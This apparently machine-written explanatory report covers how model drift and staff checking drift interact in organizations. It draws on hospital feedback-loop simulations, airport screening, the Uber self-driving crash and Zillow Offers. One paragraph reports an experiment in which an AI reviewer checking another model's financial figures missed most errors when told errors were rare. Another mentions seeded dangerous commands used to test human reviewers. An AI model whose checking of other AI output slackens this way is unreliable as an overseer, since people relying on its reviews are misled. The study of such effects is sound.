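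Later work relaxes the assumption. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets people's response depend on their current state as well as on the model, and gives conditions under which retraining still converges. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, describes an extension in which people lose trust in the model when its predictions are inaccurate. Retraining converges there too if the response is not too sensitive. These results show what can happen under stated assumptions. Applying them to a real office would require measuring how strongly its data respond to its model.

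### Simulations with hospital records

Two research teams have simulated such loops with real patients' records. Vaid and colleagues used 130,000 critical care admissions, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). They simulated three scenarios with models that predict death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care.

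In one scenario, a hospital used a model that predicts death and then retrained it once. The retrained model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, was 9% to 39% lower. For example, if the original model correctly left 800 of 1,000 survivors unflagged, the retrained model would leave 488 to 728 unflagged. False alarms would rise from 200 to between 272 and 512.

In another scenario, the hospital first used a kidney model and then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity before anyone had used it, because the hospital's records already contained the effects of care that the kidney model had prompted. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid concludes that "we live in a model-eat-model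 world". An organization can therefore contaminate one model's data by introducing another, even if different departments own them.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a harsher loop using 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of the patients had died. They simulated a case in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor believes it and gives palliative care instead of trying to cure the patient, who then dies. The record shows the prediction as correct, and the next version of the model is trained on it. Wrongly predicting survival doesn't have this effect, because the patient dies even with treatment.

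The researchers reproduced this by changing the patient's label from "survived" to "died" whenever the model raised a false alarm and the doctor followed it. They then updated the model on the altered labels. After each update, they reset the cut-off so that 20% of the surviving patients in the available data would trigger a false alarm. Because those data included the altered labels, the false-alarm rate among separate test patients kept rising. In a logistic regression model, the AUROC stayed level because the model's ranking of patients by risk barely changed.

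Another test compared yearly updates with leaving the model unchanged after 1997. A random forest updated every year did much better than the unchanged one without the feedback loop, but worse with it. Refitting on only the latest year's data was among the worst methods, although it is a natural response to ordinary drift because it removes old data.

Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst-case analysis, and its central assumption is that every false alarm a doctor follows ends in death. The size of the losses in both simulations depends on the loops the researchers built in. The results are therefore strong evidence that routine retraining can make a model worse, but weak evidence of how often this happens in real hospitals.

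### Decisions that become labels

In these simulations, acting on the prediction changed what happened to the patient. A loop can also form when only the record changes. The claims office has no independent way to learn whether a policy covers a claim, so it archives each final decision, and engineers later treat those decisions as the correct answers.

When staff catch 400 of the model's 500 errors, the other 100 enter the archive as correct decisions. An engineer who compares the model's answers with the archive finds only 400 disagreements and measures an error rate of 4% instead of 5%. If staff catch only 40% of the errors, they correct 200 and the other 300 enter the archive. The measured error rate then falls to 2%, even though the model hasn't improved.

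If the engineers retrain on this archive, each month of training data will include 300 of the old model's mistakes labelled "correct". These will mostly be errors that clerks find hard to notice or no longer look for. If clerks usually miss handwritten amendments, for instance, the next model will learn to ignore them too.

Medical labels can depend on staff decisions in a similar way. In their test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics within certain time limits. To count as a sepsis case, the patient also needed signs of organ failure. If an alert leads a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, it makes the patient more likely to meet the definition that researchers then use to judge the alert.

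Some evidence points against a large effect of this kind. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed in line with past rates at all four health systems after the new version arrived. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't show what the rate would have been without any alerts.

Research on language models suggests that the proportion of contaminated examples matters. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained repeatedly on generated text lost variety or degenerated in other ways. The 2023 survey of performative prediction, however, describes a proof that retraining converges if the share of data from earlier models is small enough. In the claims office, practice drift would increase that share. If clerks approve half the decisions without reading them, half the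 archive consists of the model's own answers, even though every entry carries a clerk's name.

### What staff can do without the model

People may also get worse at a task that a model usually helps them with. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared examinations that doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

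Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The study was observational, however, and the before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes over those months. Critics pointed to the workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Busier doctors may find fewer growths. Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may have become less attentive after getting used to a system that pointed things out, without losing any skill. The study gives a reason to measure unaided performance after introducing a model, but it doesn't settle why performance fell or whether it would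 recover.

An organization can also lose knowledge that no single person holds. Gerlach and colleagues propose a model in which organizations naturally forget things over time, and traditional rule-based software helps slow the loss because it stores knowledge in a stable form. In the claims office, a programmed rule about amended policies would keep working after the clerk who suggested it had retired.

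A machine-learning model depends on past data, so it drifts as the work changes, and the knowledge it stores becomes less reliable. People then have to repair the model. Gerlach and colleagues argue that repeated cycles of use and repair can, under some conditions, speed up the loss of the organization's knowledge. In the claims office, this could happen if clerks stopped deciding difficult claims themselves. When the model drifts, engineers ask experienced clerks which of its answers are wrong. A few years later, some of those clerks have left, and their replacements have mostly learned the work by approving the model's decisions. The next repair then relies on people who know less about the claims and may leave more errors in the model.

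This is a theory about how the loss could happen, and Gerlach and colleagues don't treat it as inevitable. They stress that people need to stay deliberately involved in the work alongside the automation. A repair could even add to what staff know, for example if new clerks had to work through the disputed claims and explain their decisions.

### Complaints, corrections and repairs

Some reactions slow drift down. If staff notice a model making more mistakes, they may trust it less and check it more closely. Adam and colleagues added this reaction to their simulation by setting

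trust at update t = 1 − false-alarm rate after the previous update.

Trust here is the probability that a doctor follows the model instead of their own judgment. Doctors follow the model 80% of the time if its false-alarm rate is 20%, and half the time if the rate rises to 50%. Adam and colleagues based this rule on an experiment in which people's trust fell when they saw a model perform badly, whatever accuracy its makers had reported at the start.

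This reaction slowed the rise in false alarms for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, but it didn't help with a random forest. The simulation based the doctors' trust on false alarms in the original training records. As the random forest's cut-off rose, false alarms on those records fell, so the simulated doctors trusted the model more even as it did worse on new patients. Doctors in a real hospital could be misled in the same way if they judged a model by an old test report. Steady skepticism worked better, because for both methods false alarms rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time than when they always followed it.

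Complaints can also correct practice drift, but they usually reveal only some of the errors. In the claims office, the 100 uncorrected errors each month consist of 40 wrong refusals and 60 wrong approvals. If half of the wrongly refused customers complain, the office gets 20 justified complaints. When the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, wrong refusals double to 80 and justified complaints double to 40. The manager may then tell clerks to check refusals more carefully. Wrong approvals have also doubled, to 120, but customers who receive money they weren't owed have little reason to complain. The clerks may therefore spend more time on refusals and even less on approvals.

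Corrections slow model drift when they provide accurate training examples. If clerks read every claim properly and record why they changed a decision, the archive contains fewer of the model's own mistakes. Engineers can also leave out doubtful examples. Adam and colleagues tested three ways of doing this and were surprised that the crudest, discarding every new case the model had flagged as positive, worked best. Its results came closest to those of an ideal method that removed only the false labels. But it also discards genuine positive cases, which were already scarce. It improved the AUROC on these records even without a feedback loop, so it may work less well on other data.

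Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model, so that the model can learn to distinguish a patient who was never at risk from one whom early treatment saved. To do this, an organization needs to know when a prediction influenced a decision. Vaid and colleagues advise hospitals to track this because most of the proposed remedies depend on it. In the claims office, this would mean recording whether a clerk had reached a decision before seeing the model's answer, and whether they opened the file at all.

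## How the two drifts multiply, and how to measure each

Suppose the invented claims office buys a better model and trains its clerks well. The model now gets 2% of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong instead of 5%, and the clerks catch 90% of its errors instead of 80%. Let N be the number of decisions, e the model's error rate and c the catch rate. If the clerks never change a correct decision, the number of wrong letters that reach customers is

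missed errors = N × e × (1 − c) = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 20.

Over the next year, the model's error rate rises to 3% and the catch rate falls to 80%. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

| | Staff catch 90% | Staff catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gets 2% wrong** | 20 missed, 180 corrected | 40 missed, 160 corrected |
| **Model gets 3% wrong** | 30 missed, 270 corrected | 60 missed, 240 corrected |

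The model's change alone adds 10 missed errors, and the change in checking alone adds 20. Someone who had studied the two separately would expect a total of 50, but the office misses 60. The difference is the *interaction*:

60 − 30 − 40 + 20 = 10.

The interaction comes from the model's 100 new errors. Careful staff would have missed 10 of them, and the less careful staff miss 20. In general, the interaction is N times the rise in e times the fall in c, so it grows quickly when both drifts are large. If e reached 6% and c fell to 60%, adding the separate effects would give 120 missed errors, but the office would miss 240.

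Whether the two drifts interact, however, depends on the scale. The model's error rate is 1.5 times what it was and the share of errors that staff miss has doubled, so missed errors are 3 times what they were. Multiplying the two changes accounts for the whole increase, so there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale. There is one on an additive scale, because adding the separate increases of 50% and 100% would give only 2.5 times as many missed errors.

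### Dividing the extra errors between two causes

The model's share of the 40 extra missed errors depends on which change comes first. If the model changes first, it adds 10 errors and the change in checking then adds 30. If checking changes first, it adds 20 and the model then adds another 20. Averaging over the two orders assigns 15 errors to the model and 25 to checking.

That average is a fair way to divide responsibility, but it's a poor guide to what to fix. Restoring the old model would cut missed errors from 60 to 40, and restoring the old checking would cut them from 60 to 30. Those savings of 20 and 30 add up to more than the total increase of 40 because either repair removes the interaction.

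*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that filled all four cells, though with improvements instead of drift. In it, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for one of two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. The researchers then ran each group's prompts through both models and measured how closely the results resembled the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

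With the old prompts, the new model scored 0.0084 higher than the old model. The new prompts on the old model gained only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. Changing both gained 0.0164, which is 0.0060 more than the sum of the separate gains, and this excess is the interaction. Jahani and colleagues credit the model with 51% of the gain, which is its share if the model changes first, but its share is 88% if the prompts change first. The claim that half the gain came from users therefore depends on which change is counted first.

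In that experiment, practice meant writing prompts, and nobody checked for errors. A brief search found no study that varied both a model's error rate and the care with which people checked it in a working organization. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) comes fairly close. It simulates a system in which AI flags possible payment errors in the US food-assistance programme and a reviewer tries to correct them. It lowers the AI's detection rate and the reviewers' success rate, but only one at a time. With AI-only review, either change alone leaves 17 jurisdictions meeting their target.

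In the simulated agency, the joint effect might well be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Suppose the AI detects 80% of the errors within its reach and reviewers fix 80% of those, so 64% are fixed. If either rate falls to 60%, the agency fixes 48%, a loss of 16 percentage points. If both fall to 60%, it fixes 36%, a loss of 28 points rather than 32, because an error the AI has already missed can't be lost again at review. Both steps have to succeed in this agency, whereas in the claims office staff are a backup for the model, and a wrong letter goes out only if both fail. An organization needs to know which arrangement it has before it assumes that two drifts will make each other worse.

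### When engineers repair only the errors that staff find

The table treats e and c as if neither affected the other. But engineers often learn of a model's errors from the people who correct them, so weaker checking also slows repairs. Suppose e would rise by an amount a each month if nobody intervened, and that repairs lower it in proportion to the errors staff detect:

e next month = e + a − b × e × c.

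The error rate settles where the two changes cancel, which means that b × e × c = a, or

e × c = a/b.

The left side is the correction rate. Once the office has settled, the correction rate is therefore the same whatever the catch rate is. With invented values of 0.18 percentage points for a and 0.1 for b, it is always 1.8%:

| Catch rate | Error rate once settled | Corrections a month | Missed errors a month |
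|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 180 | 20 |
| 80% | 2.25% | 180 | 45 |
| 60% | 3% | 180 | 120 |
| 50% | 3.6% | 180 | 180 |

When the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, corrections drop from 180 to 160 a month and missed errors rise from 20 to 40. Engineers hear about fewer errors, so the model slowly gets worse. Staff then have more errors to find, so they make more corrections, reaching about 173 a month a year later. Missed errors have also risen, to about 43 a month, and are still rising, even though a chart of corrections shows a dip followed by a recovery.

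Real repairs are less regular than this. One fix can remove a hundred errors of the same kind, and an office that rents its model may only be able to add rules around it. The loop would be worse than the table shows if engineers retrained the model on an archive that records missed errors as correct answers.

### When staff make up for a worse model

The two drifts can also cancel out for a while. Leaving repairs aside, suppose the model's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and the experienced clerks notice, read more carefully and catch 95% of the errors. They miss 20 of the 400 errors, as many as before. Customers see no difference, but the clerks now make 380 corrections a month instead of 180.

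Then several of the experienced clerks leave, and the catch rate goes back to 90%. Missed errors double to 40. The catch rate is now the same as at the start, so the whole increase in missed errors since the start comes from the model. The clerks' extra effort had delayed that increase. An investigator who looked only at the month the clerks left would see no change in the model and would blame staff turnover.

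### Testing the assumptions

The formula is true by definition, because missed errors always equal the number of errors times the share that staff miss. But the assumption that c stays at 90% when e rises may be wrong.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a reason to expect otherwise. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ),

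where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A checker who knows the model's error rate weighs the minutes spent against the cost of a missed error. The best choice is to check longer as the error rate rises, and the share of outputs that go out wrong then stays constant. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it costs 10 hours. The constant share is about 0.85%.

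If these figures held in the claims office, clerks would catch 58% of errors when the model got 2% of letters wrong and 72% when it got 3% wrong, so they would miss 85 wrong letters a month in both cases. If the error rate rose to 3% but clerks believed it was still 2%, they would keep catching 58% and miss 127. The constant catch rate in the four-cell table therefore applies to staff who haven't noticed the model getting worse.

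Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked nine financial figures in each of 40 briefs drafted by another model. One figure was wrong in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewer was given the true rate, it caught every error. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it caught only a quarter of the errors, and 22.5% of the briefs went through with a wrong figure. The instructions also stated the costs of checking and of mistakes, which clerks seldom know, so the experiment is weak evidence about people.

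Experiments with people suggest that the catch rate depends on how common errors are. Live Science's *Airport Security Unlikely to Spot Hard-to-Find Weapons* describes an experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 7% of weapons when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 2% did. If clerks behave similarly, their catch rate will rise somewhat as the model gets worse, partly offsetting model drift, and fall as the model improves. An update that cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% prevents no wrong letters if the catch rate drops from 90% to 80%.

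The catch rate also varies by kind of error. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games. When the AI misjudged a case, people using it were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people working alone. When the AI also described the scene wrongly, the figures were 9.8% and 30.6%. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing the work of AI agents missed small errors with large consequences. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

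With several kinds of error, the formula becomes a sum over kinds k:

missed errors = N × Σ eₖ × (1 − cₖ).

Staff miss 10 of the 100 new errors in the four-cell table if they catch 90% of them. They miss only 2 if the errors are obvious and they catch 98%, and 18 if the errors are subtle and they catch 82%. The average catch rate can therefore change while every clerk works as before, as with the provider's updates.

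Errors may also come in clusters. If staff miss an average of 20 out of 200 errors a month and the errors are independent, the number missed will vary by about 4 from month to month. If the errors instead come in 20 batches of 10 that staff catch or miss as a group, perhaps because the errors in each batch involve the same unusual policy, the number will vary by about 13. Staff will then miss none in roughly one month in eight, and a manager could take such a month as proof that the checking works.

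Clustering also raises the average number of missed errors if errors are most common when checking is weakest. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases every month. In quiet months the model gets 1% wrong and staff catch 95% of the errors, while in stormy months it gets 3% wrong and they catch 85%. If the two kinds of month are equally common, the average rates are still 2% and 90%, which would give 20 missed errors a month. The office actually misses 5 in a quiet month and 45 in a stormy one, an average of 25. Workload could easily produce this pattern. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation-security research, describes airport screeners whose detection of prohibited items began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

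Three findings would count against the model. If staff caught enough additional errors to keep missed errors level as errors became more common, Lijo's account would be better. If the cell with both changes had about 50 missed errors, the drifts would add rather than multiply. If corrections stayed near 160 long after the catch rate fell to 80%, the model would be wrong about the repair loop.

Counting missed errors in ordinary months is a slow way to detect the interaction. With one month of data per cell, chance moves the estimated interaction by about 12, even if errors are independent, while the interaction itself is only 10. The office would need about a year of data per cell to have a good chance of detecting it. Measuring e and c separately, on larger samples, is more practical.

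### Replayed cases and seeded errors

A buyer who tests updates on stored cases can also use those cases to measure the model's part of the drift. If the office runs 5,000 of them through both models, error rates of 2% for the old model and 3% for the new one would produce about 100 and 150 errors. Jahani and colleagues reran all their prompts, including those for the original model, at the same time and on the same infrastructure, so that changes at the provider between dates couldn't distort the comparison.

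Replay can also be done after the fact. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County where a technical fault had fed wrong inputs into a risk model. They recalculated the scores that call workers should have seen and compared them with the scores the workers were shown. Workers were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because these workers also had information from the call and the family's records, their catch rate may not apply to staff who see little besides the model's answer.

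Replay runs both models on the same old cases, so it can detect changes in the model but not in the world. To find data or concept drift, the office also needs a sample of this month's claims, with answers that experts work out without relying on the model or the clerks.

To measure the catch rate, the office can put seeded errors, which are wrong decisions with known answers, into the clerks' normal queue and count how many the clerks correct. Anthropic seeded an error of this kind when it replaced an ordinary permission request on testers' screens with a dangerous command. If the office seeds 200 errors under each way of working, catch rates of 90% and 80% would give about 180 and 160 corrections, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The software has to intercept the seeded errors that clerks approve, so that no customer receives one.

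The two methods together can fill all four cells. The office collects errors that the old and new models made in replay, then seeds both sets into the work of staff following the old practice and staff following the new one. This gives a separate catch rate for each combination, so the office doesn't have to assume that staff catch the new model's errors as easily as the old one's. The old practice is harder to recreate than the old model. The office may still be able to run a copy of last January's model, but it can't store the way clerks read claims then. Clerks asked to follow the old manual would apply the old rules but may not read with the same attention, so the office has to start seeding before it suspects any drift.

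A third method is to compare the same items before and after people check them. *For the record*, a review of voice-transcription tools in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in computer-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those percentages count errors, the checkers caught about 88% of them. The paper also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

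### Lessons from airport screening

Airports have seeded errors on a large scale for years through *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Maguire and Dunn planned an early American test of the method on screeners who judge the alarms of an automatic explosives detector, a job close to that of staff who check a model, but most published evidence concerns screeners who search the images themselves.

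*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 projected threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The target rate was a projected threat in 2.9% of bags. The researchers first asked how many threats a screener has to see before the score is informative. They measured how informative the scores were by their *reliability*, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance.

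In the first half-year, 93 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. By the last half-year, the same reliability took 189 threats, because most screeners were finding nearly all of them and their scores were hard to tell apart. Decisions about individuals, such as who needs retraining, require a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 threats per screener at first and 324 at the end. A claims office would have to seed many errors to judge each clerk, but far fewer to track the office as a whole.

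Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds that a screener found the item rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in score. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, which was lower than their scores on projected threats. Some projected threats are probably too easy. Buser and colleagues report that screeners rated about a third of a sample of the images as unrealistic in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

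A similar gap would matter in the claims office. If staff caught 90% of seeded errors but only 79% of real ones, they would miss 42 real errors a month instead of 20. The seeded rate could still show whether checking was getting better or worse if the gap stayed the same, but it might not. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the stored images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced every year.

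Seeding can also change the behavior it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar shapes and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and gave feedback. The students then found more of the real targets. In an experiment with two target letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the extra trials, and students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials, but didn't inspect more of each image.

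If the claims office seeded only wrong refusals, clerks might get better at finding those while their checking of approvals kept declining, and the measured catch rate would rise. The seeded errors should therefore include every important kind, in roughly the proportions in which the model makes them. It would also be better to spread them over several months, because adding 200 in one month would double the number of errors clerks encounter, which could make them more alert.

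An audit of letters already sent can serve the same purpose as the covert tests, since it examines real errors. But if 20 letters in 10,000 are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain one wrong letter on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. The office could audit mainly the kinds of claim where seeded errors most often get past its clerks, and keep a smaller random sample for errors nobody has thought to seed.

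## Uber's test cars and Zillow's house buying: two cases in which both changed

Few organizations have measured a model's errors and their own checking at the same time, so anyone looking for a real case has to piece it together from investigations and court papers. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In November 2021, the property website Zillow closed its house-buying business, which used a pricing model. The evidence about Uber is much better, because federal investigators had the car's data and a video of the person in the driver's seat. Most public information about how Zillow's staff set prices comes from shareholders suing the company.

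### Uber: the months before the crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving software in Volvo XC90s on public roads. An employee called the vehicle operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated and published its main findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

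In June 2017, when Uber hired the operator who was later in the crash, two people rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It had installed a tablet that reduced the note-taking to one or two taps, and it told the NTSB that using one operator per car let it run more cars. The operator in the crash began working alone on 25 October.

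The software kept changing too. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, operators attended a daily briefing on the latest tests or software upgrades. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the car's software version as 2018.071.3p1. If the first two numbers are the year and the day of the year, it dates from 12 March, six days before the crash. The NTSB did not compare it with earlier versions, so there is no evidence that the software had become worse.

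The surroundings had hardly changed. The car was on an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Uber's operators told investigators that they had encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered this.

### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

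| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
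| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which showed that it was moving across the road. The software then relied on assumptions about the new class, such as that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and unknown objects would stay where they were. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assume by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

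Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate of change in deceleration to 5 m/s³. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still avoid a collision within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to act in such an emergency, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

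A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the limits mattered more than the delay. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to only 30 to 35 mph, because deceleration would have taken up to 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. After the crash, Uber raised the second limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

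The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the pedestrian function was meant for speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule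 so that the two systems could run together.

### The person in the driver's seat

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it names her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's actions, and Arizona's weak oversight.

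Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a test car. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. She had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

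### Which changes Uber considered together

Uber did consider the tablet and the smaller crew together, since it argued that the tablet had made one person's workload manageable. The NTSB objects that the second person had also kept watch and reminded the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

The NTSB describes no assessment of the combined effect of the smaller crew, the braking delay and the disabled Volvo functions. All three reduced protection against the same event, a hazard that Uber's software failed to handle. A management of change procedure should prompt someone to notice this. But Uber's test group had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations had taken on the safety manager's duties without experience in safety management. The group had a technical safety team, according to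 the NTSB, so someone may have discussed the changes together without leaving a record. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended a formal process for approving and testing changes to the operator's screen before they reached the whole fleet, which suggests that any review of the tablet in 2017 had been informal.

Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance links two of these decisions, crew size and speed. To test on roads with limits above 25 mph, a company must put a second person in the car or show the state that it has an enhanced training plan for a single driver.

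### How much of this was drift

Uber deliberately chose to delay braking, deactivate Volvo's functions and use a smaller crew, so none of these decisions fits the definition of organizational drift as gradual and mostly unplanned. The software's failure to expect people to cross mid-block was a design weakness, and there is no evidence that it had grown over time.

The clearest example of drift is Uber's drug-testing policy, though it had no bearing on the crash. The policy required a drug test before employment, but the only employees who had taken one had started in or before May 2017, according to the NTSB. The rule remained official policy after people had stopped following it, much as in Snook's account of practical drift. Nobody tested the operator after the crash either, although the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.

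Supervision may have drifted too, but Uber couldn't document how often it had checked the videos, so nobody can tell whether the checks had become less frequent. It is also unclear when the operator began watching her phone, because she had spent 152 hours in cars that were driving themselves and the NTSB analyzed her glances only on the last trip.

Uber's earlier record gave it little reason to worry. Since September 2016, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Rasmussen warned that weakened defences can go unnoticed in this way.

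### One crash and the multiplication account

The crash fits the formula for missed errors, because the software and the operator both had to fail for it to happen. Uber's design also linked the two, since the braking delay was acceptable only if an attentive person would brake instead. A smaller crew therefore made the same braking code more dangerous.

Suppose each of two operators looks away from the road 34% of the time, independently of the other. Nobody is watching about 12% of the time with both operators in the car, and 34% of the time with only one. If the software mishandles 100 hazards, removing the second operator leaves about 22 more of them with nobody watching. If it mishandles 200, the increase is about 44. The effect of removing the second operator therefore depends on how often the software mishandles hazards. The real effect could have been smaller, because the second operator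 spent part of the time on a laptop, or larger, because few people would watch television on duty next to a colleague.

That calculation shows how an interaction could arise, but one crash can't show that it did. Investigators would need failure rates for an earlier and a later version of the software, each measured with one operator and with two. The evidence establishes that the crew changed, but not that the software's failure rate did.

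The evidence about what could have prevented the crash is stronger. An attentive operator or Volvo's own system would probably have prevented it or made it less severe. Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. These safeguards backed each other up, so the crash required several failures at once, though some of those failures may have been there from the start.

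The NTSB describes one interaction, but it is between two organizational failings. The agency concludes that removing the second operator "exacerbated" the effect of Uber's poor supervision. It reached this conclusion by reasoning, since it had no data comparing crews with one and two operators.

The NTSB also cites research showing that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails, so better software could have made operators less attentive. The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it had no figures on how her attention changed as the software improved.

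Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018 with two people in each car, a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away, Volvo's braking switched on, no braking delay, and a top speed of 25 mph. Making all these changes together was sensible for safety, but it means later results can't show how much each one helped.

### Zillow: from analysts to overlays

Zillow's website lets people look up the estimated value of a house. In April 2018, the company also started buying houses to resell, in a business it called Zillow Offers, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. It had to make each offer months before it could recover the money, because it first had to renovate the house and find a buyer.

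The sequence below separates what the company said from what the shareholders allege.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2018 | Zillow buys houses, at first combining an algorithm's price with the judgment of pricing analysts | Starting date reported; pricing method alleged |
| 25 February 2021 | In some markets, Zillow starts making initial offers from its *Zestimate*, the value its pricing model gives a house, without a pricing expert | Programme announced by Zillow; removal of the expert alleged |
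| Mid-2021 | "Project Ketchup" adds *overlays*, which raise offers above the algorithm's price | Alleged |
| July to September 2021 | Zillow buys 9,680 houses and sells 3,032 | Company figures |
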